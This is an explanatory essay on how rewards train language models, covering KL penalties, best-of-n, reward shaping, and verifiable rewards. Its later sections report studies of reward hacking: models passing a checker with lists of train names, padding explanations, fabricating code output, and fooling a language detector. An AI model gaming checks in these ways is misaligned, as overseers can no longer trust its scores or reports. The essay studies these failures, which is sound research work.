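# Rewarding helpfulness and creativity: general reward signals compared with task-specific ones

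## How a reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward for how well it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, once a model can write fluent text and imitate example answers. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), its first large-scale use on such models was OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. What the model learns at this stage depends mostly on where the reward comes from.

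Suppose one person asks a model for 17 × 24 and another types "help me write to my estranged brother". Training on either request requires a number for each reply. A few lines of code can score the multiplication, giving 1 if the reply ends in 408 and 0 otherwise. The letter has no single correct answer, and its quality depends on what happened between the brothers, most of which the request leaves out. One reader will like a short letter with no apology that another finds cold. The real test is whether the brother writes back, but that happens too late to use in training. People can judge the letter instead, but their judgments are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early studies of human feedback in which pairs of annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

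The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to the text so far, so the only randomness is in its choice of tokens. As Yang and colleagues describe, the reward usually comes only at the end, and every earlier step gets zero. For most purposes, one can treat the whole response as a single action with a single score.

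The intended objective is what the designers want from that act, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the score that training uses in its place. For the sum, the two nearly match, although a checker that tests only the final number gives full marks to a reply that reached 408 by faulty steps. For the letter, no available score measures the intended objective directly.

### One training step

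The model writes several replies to a prompt, and each reply gets a score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* simplifies the update to the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make a given reply more likely, multiplied by a number for how good that reply was. The reply becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

That number is usually the advantage, which is the reward minus an average. Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 eight times and gets it right three times. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct reply has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Many training methods then divide by the standard deviation of the group, which here gives about +1.29 and −0.77. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes this procedure with groups of 32 replies.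 If the replies in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is one reason to choose problems of the right difficulty. The GLM-5 team kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could.

The same calculation works less well for the letter. Suppose the scorer gives eight letters marks between 6.1 and 6.4 out of ten. Dividing by the spread makes the update as strong as if the marks had run from 2 to 9. If the letters were about equally good, the model has taken a full-sized step in a direction set by noise. Algorithms that have no separate model for estimating the value of each token also apply one advantage to the whole reply, so a stock phrase in a winning letter becomes more likely along with whatever made the letter win. These accidental effects should average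 out over many prompts, but the effect of a phrase that consistently raises the score will not.

### The penalty for straying

Korbak and colleagues point out that if maximum reward were the only aim, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Everyone who used the same words to ask for help with a brother would get an identical letter. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety does not raise the average reward.

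The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference policy, and to charge the trained policy for moving away from it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the training of a policy on a reward learned from people's judgements, made this objective standard:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, r the proxy reward and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy found unlikely. The weight λ sets the price of that movement, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. (Many papers write β for λ.)

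This problem has an exact solution:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by λ. It then divides each product by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

With only two possible responses, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the reference policy answers 408, the right answer, with probability 0.2 and something wrong with probability 0.8, the rewards are 1 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The right answer gets 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.478 and the wrong one 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8. These sum to 2.278, so the trained policy is right with probability 1.478/2.278, or about 0.65. A policy that always answered 408 would earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference would be log 5 ≈ 1.61 (using natural logarithms), for a total of 1 − 0.5 × 1.61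 ≈ 0.195. That is below the optimum's 0.41 and very slightly below the 0.2 from leaving the model untouched. With λ at 0.1, the optimal policy is right more than 99.9% of the time.

The best attainable total is λ · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) over responses from the reference policy. A developer can therefore estimate this total for a given prompt before training by sampling responses from the model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) sets out this estimate for rewards that depend only on whether a response is right or wrong.

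Ties between scores affect how much variety the optimal policy keeps, which matters when comparing rewards. Many different texts end in 408, all of them score 1, and the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct replies, and so their variety, however small λ gets. Letters with decimal scores rarely tie, so the top-scoring letter's probability approaches 1 as λ shrinks.

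Small score differences also matter much more when λ is low. If one letter outscores another by 0.1, a λ of 0.5 multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.22, while a λ of 0.01 multiplies them by about 22,000. A difference of a tenth of a point is weak evidence of a reader's preference, yet at the lower setting it almost entirely decides between the two letters.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as evidence and the trained policy as the posterior. I think the benefit of this interpretation is mainly practical.

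Training can fail in two ways. The target distribution can be wrong because the reward misses what people want, or training can fall short of a good target. A better optimiser helps with the second problem, but if the target is wrong, it only moves the model to that target sooner.

How developers set λ has changed a good deal. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* of his RLHF course that the first work to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to adjust λ by at most 2% per step to stay near it. Later recipes mostly used a small constant. Many recent ones, especially for mathematics, code and tool use, have no KL penalty. The GLM-5 team removed it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement. The TMax team, which developed a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made training collapses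 less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on λ = 0.

Lambert attributes the change to rewards from a checking program being much less prone to overoptimisation (the stage at which more proxy reward brings worse answers) than rewards from a learned model. Without the penalty, the exact solution above no longer describes the result. The model is still partly restrained from moving far from its starting point, because these algorithms limit the size of each update and a model that learns from its own samples tends to find solutions close to where it began.

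### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses a reward without training anything. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n optimizes the proxy reward more strongly, much as a smaller λ does. For the model that gets the sum right one time in five, the best of 4 responses is right 59% of the time and the best of 16 about 97%.

Researchers commonly measure how far this moves the output from the reference policy with a simple formula:

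KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this gives 0.64, for n = 16 it gives 1.84, and for n = 1,000 only 5.9. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula gives an upper bound, not the exact divergence. In the paper's counterexample, there are two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The true divergence can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the sum, treated as two possible answers, the best of 16 has a true divergence of 1.44, compared with the formula's 1.84. The formula comes close when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its n draws, which is a safe assumption for letters but not for short answers.

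Best-of-n is crude and inefficient, since it generates n replies to produce one, but it is hard to outperform. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which, at a given KL divergence, it won more comparisons against the reference policy than reinforcement learning with a penalty did. It is also convenient for experiments, because the experimenter can optimize harder for a reward by drawing more samples.

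### Where the number comes from

Both methods take the reward as given. Three sources of it are in wide use:

- A program compares the reply with a known answer or runs the model's code against tests, and training on its verdict goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).
- A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which they would prefer, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of preferring one to the other.
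- An LLM judge, a language model with instructions to grade, works through a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the prompt, and marks each one as met or not.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even with a way to check answers, a developer must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. A model can also learn from several sources of reward. For general conversation and writing, *GLM-5* describes a combination of fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write an evaluation. The team found that rules were precise but covered only what a rule can express. Scoring models gave a steady signal, but the model being trained could exploit it through superficial patterns. The evaluating language models were harder to exploit this way but graded less consistently.

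All of these are proxies. Korbak and colleagues describe reward models this way, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about rubrics. The policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's author intended. The general worry, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

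The exact solution shows how this can happen. The proxy reward r is the true quality of a response plus an error, so the factor exp(r/λ) is the product of an exponential of the quality and an exponential of the error, and lowering λ magnifies both. The error is zero for almost every reply to 17 × 24, but it varies between drafts of the letter, and nobody can compute it. As a developer samples more drafts of the letter, the highest-scoring draft is therefore more likely to be overrated.

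## Reward shaping and what it guarantees

Reward shaping means adding to or transforming a reward so that a policy learns faster or more safely while still pursuing the same goal. Choosing the goal is reward design. The two are easy to confuse because a bonus that a designer adds as a hint can become the policy's actual goal. The term "shaping" comes from animal training. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed the idea in 1938 as a way to build complex behaviour by guiding animals through simple steps.

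The standard example is the simulated bicycle in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where an agent had to learn both to stay upright and to ride to a particular place. An agent that keeps falling over will almost never get there by accident, so a reward on arrival alone teaches it very little. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

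### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. In their setting, an agent in state s takes an action, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at most 1, so later rewards count for less, or for the same if γ is exactly 1. The designer picks any function φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds this bonus to every step:

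F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is then optimal without it, and the reverse also holds. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

Σ γᵗ [γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)] = γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to T − 1

The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, with the same power of γ. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In a task that never ends, the final term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

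The equal shift also keeps near-optimal policies near-optimal. A policy that falls one point short of the optimum without the bonus still falls one point short with it. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a similar result from 1975, under the name "transformation method".

The form is also necessary in a limited sense, because for any bonus of another form there is a task in which it changes the optimal policy. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the task works therefore has to use a potential. Another bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, rewarding forward steps is safe in a corridor where the agent can't turn round. *Reward Shaping* calls the 1999 result a partial converse because its proof makes an assumption about the possible transitions between states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022)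 characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

### A loop with numbers

Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use a small version of the bicycle problem in which four positions lead to a goal. Each move between neighbouring positions, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the move from the last position into the goal gives a reward of 100. Without discounting (γ = 1), the direct ride from the first position earns 97.

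The designer could add 3 to the reward for every forward move between positions, or could give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 0 at the goal. A detour here is one extra move forward and one back.

| Reward | Direct ride to the goal | Each detour |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −3 + 100 = 97 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| +3 for each forward move | 3 × 2 + 100 = 106 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| Potential | 3 × 2 + (100 − 9) = 97 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

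With the naive bonus, one more detour always adds a point, so no policy that reaches the goal is optimal. A time limit doesn't fix this. If the agent has 1,000 moves, its best plan is to make 498 detours and enter the goal on the last move, for a total of 604. With the potential, the agent still earns 2 points for each forward move, so it gets rewards before it reaches the goal, but it loses the 3 points when it retreats.

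The γ in the formula matters too. If γ is 0.99 and the designer leaves it out of the bonus, moving from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 and back earns 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03 after discounting, a small reward for returning to the starting potential. With γ included, the two bonuses are 2.97 and −3, which cancel exactly once the second is discounted.

The potential at the end of a ride also needs care, because unequal potentials across several possible endings reward the agent for reaching one rather than another. With a single goal, any fixed value there would shift the total reward of every finished ride equally.

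The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent could then pick the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows those values in advance, so designers approximate them. For example, in a grid where 80% of moves succeed, the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a fair estimate of the number of moves left, and the negative of that estimate can serve as the potential.

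How much potential-based shaping speeds up learning varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that it made learning only slightly faster but was much less sensitive to how large the designer made the shaping terms.

### Bonuses that a language model wrote

Most shaping in practice has no such guarantee. Designers give bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key, and adjust them by hand. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write bonuses as code, mainly for small grid worlds that reward the agent only on completion. In one, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal square. Without shaping, it succeeded 2.3% of the time. With bonuses that people wrote and tuned, it succeeded every time. With rewards that the language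 model wrote in one attempt, its success rate averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across ten runs, so some rewards worked almost perfectly and others barely at all.

One of the failures closely resembles the bicycle example. The language model's code gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward while solving the task about 5% of the time. Fifty steps give the same reward as five keys at 0.2 each, and the agent can keep walking to collect more.

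A one-time bonus can't build up like this, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which route the agent prefers. A potential that rises by 0.2 when the agent picks up the key must return to zero by the end of the episode, whereas the agent keeps a one-time bonus of 0.2. If every route to the goal needs the key, every successful episode collects the same bonus, so little changes except timing. If a shorter route avoids the key, the bonus can send the agent on a detour to get it.

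Shaping also made some tasks harder to learn. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, success fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with the one-attempt rewards.

Wang and colleagues then ran short training trials and gave the results back to the language model, along with warnings about common mistakes, for up to three revisions. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the general advice, since revision with the scores alone reached 68.6% and adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised that to 87.6%. When the language model had the same advice from its first attempt, revision showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons, which covered three language models and two tasks.

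The warning about reward hacking appeared when the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. This rule needs a measure of success separate from the reward. Some simulated running tasks had no such measure, so the software recorded their success rate as zero. The warning then appeared after every trial, and the language model removed parts of the reward that had been helping. A developer who trains a model to write letters also lacks a separate measure of success.

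### When a whole response is one action

The theorem is of little use when a language model's whole response counts as one action, as in the previous section's formulas. The prompt x is then the only state before the action, and the response ends the episode. With zero potential at the end, the bonus is γ · 0 − φ(x) = −φ(x), which is the same for every response to that prompt. A training method that subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the prompt removes the bonus entirely.

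Any bonus that differs between responses to the same prompt therefore changes the goal. If a developer adds 0.1 to the score of every letter that opens with the brother's name, such letters become more likely, whether or not the name improves them.

If right answers to an arithmetic problem score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a bonus of 0.1 for showing the working can never put a wrong answer above a right one. It only affects which right answer scores highest. Scores for letters have no such gap between good and bad, so a bonus of the same size can change which letter scores highest.

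Treating each token as a step leaves more room for true shaping. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, and its potential could be an estimate of how good the finished text will be. The shaping bonuses give the model early information about which tokens helped. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the bonuses cancel by the end, so they redistribute the final score over the tokens without adding to it.

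Even then, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original reward. Randløv and Alstrøm could check whether the bicycle arrived, but a developer who wants helpful letters has only a proxy reward, and potential-based shaping would preserve its errors. A developer who adds a bonus for warmth or brevity is deciding what helpfulness means, and that is reward design even if they call it shaping.

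### Transforming a reward model's score

Work on language models also uses "reward shaping" in a looser sense, for rescaling or limiting the score from a reward model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such methods and proposed one called Preference as Reward (PAR). It compares the score r(x, y) of a response with the scores of M responses y₁, …, y_M that the reference policy wrote for the same prompt:

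r_PAR(x, y) = (1/M) Σₘ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new response to one from the reference policy. A response that scores the same as its reference gets 0.5, while one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, 4 points higher gets 0.982, and 6 points higher gets 0.998. Using one reference response worked about as well as using ten.

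The design follows two principles. First, the reward should have an upper limit. PPO, a common training algorithm, uses a separate model called the critic to predict rewards, and very large rewards make the critic harder to train. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are less trustworthy. In the experiments, the reward model's estimated preference tracked an LLM judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, and became less reliable above that.

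Fu and colleagues tested the methods with PPO on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and had another model compare each resulting policy with the model before reward training. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "celestial gardens" and "cosmic threads". The policy trained with PAR won 70.8%. The policy trained on scores rescaled between the lowest and highest so far won 67.0%, and the one trained with a log-sigmoid transform won 47.6%.

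Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average brought no benefit, even though it also limits the reward. This is probably because the upper limit rises as the policy pushes the average score up.

These figures describe the policies at the end of the run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main advantage was keeping quality high for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates. The results also varied by model and algorithm. On Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, the critic-free group-based update described earlier, raw scores had a win rate of about 84%, against 81% for PAR. On Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, PAR slowed the decline but ended near 62%, while DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, reached about 74%.

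Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps GRPO less because GRPO has no critic to stabilise. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably contributes too, because it undoes most of PAR's compression. Suppose three replies score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. PAR compresses these scores to 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which should make the update very small. After the division, however, the advantages are about −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, similar in size to the −1.22, 0 and 1.22 that the raw scores would have given.

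### Same ranking, different policy

PAR never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, because σ is strictly increasing. Best-of-n would therefore select the same response with or without PAR. But the optimal policy under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which PAR changes.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write letters A, B and C, which score 0, 2 and 6 points above a single reference response. The exact solution gives these odds:

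| Reward | λ | Odds of B over A | Odds of C over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 2,981 to 1 |
| PAR | 0.5 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| PAR | 0.095 | 55 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

At the same λ, PAR optimises much more gently. The last row shows that it does more than a larger λ would. There, λ is small enough to restore the original preference for B over A, but C still gains only a modest lead over B. This protects the policy if C's extra 4 points come from an error in the reward model, but it discards useful information if C really is much better.

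The protection weakens as λ shrinks. Fu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.005 in these experiments. At that setting, the exact optimum under PAR still favours a response 6 points above the reference over one 4 points above it by about 22 to 1. PAR therefore leaves some incentive for reward hacking, which fits their finding that it delays the hacking.

Transforming several scores before adding them up can change which response ranks highest. Suppose one letter scores 6 for helpfulness and −1 for honesty, relative to the reference, and another scores 2 for each. The first wins on raw totals, 5 to 4. After applying σ to each score, the second wins, 1.76 to 1.27, because a very high score on one quality no longer makes up for a low score on the other. Applying σ is therefore a choice about the goal, though it may well be one the developer wants to make.

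### Learning the shaping term

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) introduces MeRLa, a method in which a small neural network learns what to add to the reward model's score. The network trains on 64 auxiliary tasks before the main reward training begins. Developers then freeze it and add its output, multiplied by 0.3, to the usual score. The experiments used only one base model, LLaMA-3-8B. Chu reports that, with GRPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%.

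Chu claims the added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it is close to a sum of potential differences over tokens. Such a sum leaves behind the potential of the finished response, and the method doesn't require this potential to be zero. The proof treats the leftover term as independent of the policy, but it depends on the finished response, which the policy chooses. Chu also says the guarantee is exact only if a penalty for departing from the potential-based form reaches zero, which it did not.

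The network's training objective supports the same conclusion, because it rewards the network for helping to separate preferred responses from rejected ones to the same prompt. A bonus that satisfied the theorem with zero potential at the end would be identical for both responses, so it couldn't help separate them. MeRLa's gains may be real, but its network works more like a second reward model, and a developer would need to check it for the same errors as the first.

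## Rewards written for one task

A task-specific reward is a score that a designer defines for one kind of task, usually with a program, such as the check on 17 × 24. The program takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same reply the same score, and anyone who can read the code can see what it rewards. When it scores replies wrongly, the designer can often find the fault and fix it without changing anything else.

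Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, made such repairs one at a time to a deliberately careless arithmetic checker. The checker treated the first number in a reply as its answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong replies. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 28. Checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and reading numbers more strictly reduced the count to zero.

Stricter checks may reject correct replies because of their format. Ray also ran two open-source maths checkers on 100 replies. The more lenient one accepted ten replies that mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. The stricter one rejected those ten and accepted all 40 correct replies, but it could read only 76 of the 100, while the lenient one could read 90. If the correct replies had been more varied, the stricter checker might well have rejected some for their format.

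### Two early examples

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

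Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and found flaws in nearly all of them. They used eight sanity checks, several of which need only the written reward and some arithmetic. For example, if a reward gives 1 point per metre and takes away 100 for a collision, a car that drives 150 metres and crashes earns 50 points, more than the 0 it would earn by staying parked. Another check is to calculate how often a car could crash and still break even, which here is every 100 metres. Lowering that rate to one crash every 100 kilometres would take a penalty of 100,000 points.

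### RLVR step by step

RLVR, or training on a program's verdict, applies the same approach to language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. For mathematics it works like this:

1. The developer takes a problem with a known answer and tells the model to mark its final answer, typically by putting it in a box.
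2. The policy writes several replies.
3. A program extracts the marked answer from each reply and puts it into a standard form.
4. The program compares it with the known answer by matching text, allowing a small numerical difference or testing whether two expressions are algebraically equal.
5. Each reply gets 1 or 0, and the group-based update described earlier uses these scores.

For code, the reward program extracts the model's code and runs it on unit tests, with a time limit. Each test pairs an input with the expected result. Some developers give a reward of 1 only if every test passes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used the fraction of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for a reply without a recognisable block of code. The fraction gives the policy more to learn from, but a program that fails one test in three still gets two-thirds of the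 full reward.

### Three ways a check can miss

A check can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two separate error rates, because a check can have a high rate of one and a low rate of the other. A check can also run exactly as written and still test less than its author intended. Some researchers count this as a kind of false positive, but debugging won't fix it, so the author has to write a different check.

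Maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on configuration, with four common set-ups accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers. Checkers also accept some wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

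Unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect code, since a few tests can't cover every input. Even a proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Checks that test too little

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker that a model can pass without doing the task. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the model's answer gives each train the right direction, so a list of the eastbound trains passes even though it contains no rule.

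Helff and colleagues detected these lists of train names by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave four answers that passed only the original check. GPT-5 nano gave 368, including 184 on the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models that Helff and colleagues believed had no RLVR training gave none.

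That comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5, so we can only presume it is an RLVR model, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had such training also gave no lists. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one on the original check and one on the check with renamed trains. With the original check, the proxy reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250. Then the proxy reward kept climbing while the other score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

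Some of the lists looked like rules, and Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to hide what it was doing. But the task required a rule, so a model trying to follow the format could produce the same text.

In mathematics and code, researchers rarely have a perfect measure of good reasoning to compare with the reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task with such a measure. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features of the situation, such as the tool it wants to use and the user's role. The model must give the decision and name the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter, and the program's score served as the gold reward.

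One proxy reward checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Naming extra features could never lower that score, and the policy learned to name almost every feature. After 150 training steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, while the gold reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two policies trained on the gold reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

Another proxy checked only whether the decision was correct. Nearly every reply got it right, so the scores tied and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The gold reward ended at 0.714. Before training, this proxy had looked worse than the one for sufficient features. It ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 21% for the sufficient-features proxy. It did less damage because tied scores don't change the policy, whereas the sufficient-features proxy consistently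 pushed the policy toward padding at every step.

The padded explanations again did harm in all ten replication runs, and the harm exceeded two standard errors in seven. Its size varied, and five pre-registered attempts to explain the variation failed.

### Why random errors do little harm

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, purely at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but it still points the right way. In general, with false-positive rate ρ₊ and false-negative rate ρ₋, the difference is

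J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Subtracting the group average removes the reward that right and wrong answers share, so learning depends on J, the difference between their average rewards. If J is positive, the policy still learns, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the size of the steps.

Plesner and colleagues tested this on short Python problems with Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of replies. This reverses every advantage in the group, so on average a share 1 − 2p of the correct training signal remains, or 60% when p is 20%. At that rate, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the score without noise, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score was about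 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold. Reversing results for individual replies or single tests seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to about 0.86, though each setting had only two runs.

Other results depend heavily on the model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark.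 Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the reported tolerance for noise may be specific to Qwen.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

Random errors in a checker have no pattern for the policy to learn, but if the checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors of this kind to an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. With the perfect checker, their two models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

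In one experiment, the checker accepted any reply that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% without this error in the checker. A reply that opens with "Certainly" can still go on to do the sum correctly. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy that learned to say it wrote code it could not run and then made up the output.

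Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage under the perfect checker of replies that contain the trigger. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training collapses. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out. If it is positive, accuracy usually stalls because every reply soon earns full reward, which leaves nothing to learn from.

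The checker's error rate at the start of training predicts these outcomes poorly. When the checker accepted answers within a margin on either side of the right one, accuracy stalled. Allowing the margin on only one side let through fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, especially for the Olmo model. A one-sided margin probably teaches the policy to err consistently in that direction.

Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. When the checker rejected every reply in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and went on to learn arithmetic, while Olmo found a way to fool the language detector. Such errors do lasting harm when the policy can't avoid them, for example if the checker rejects every answer in a subject.

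When the perfect checker was used on one step in ten, progress was delayed but no longer stalled. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### A leaky test suite that did little damage

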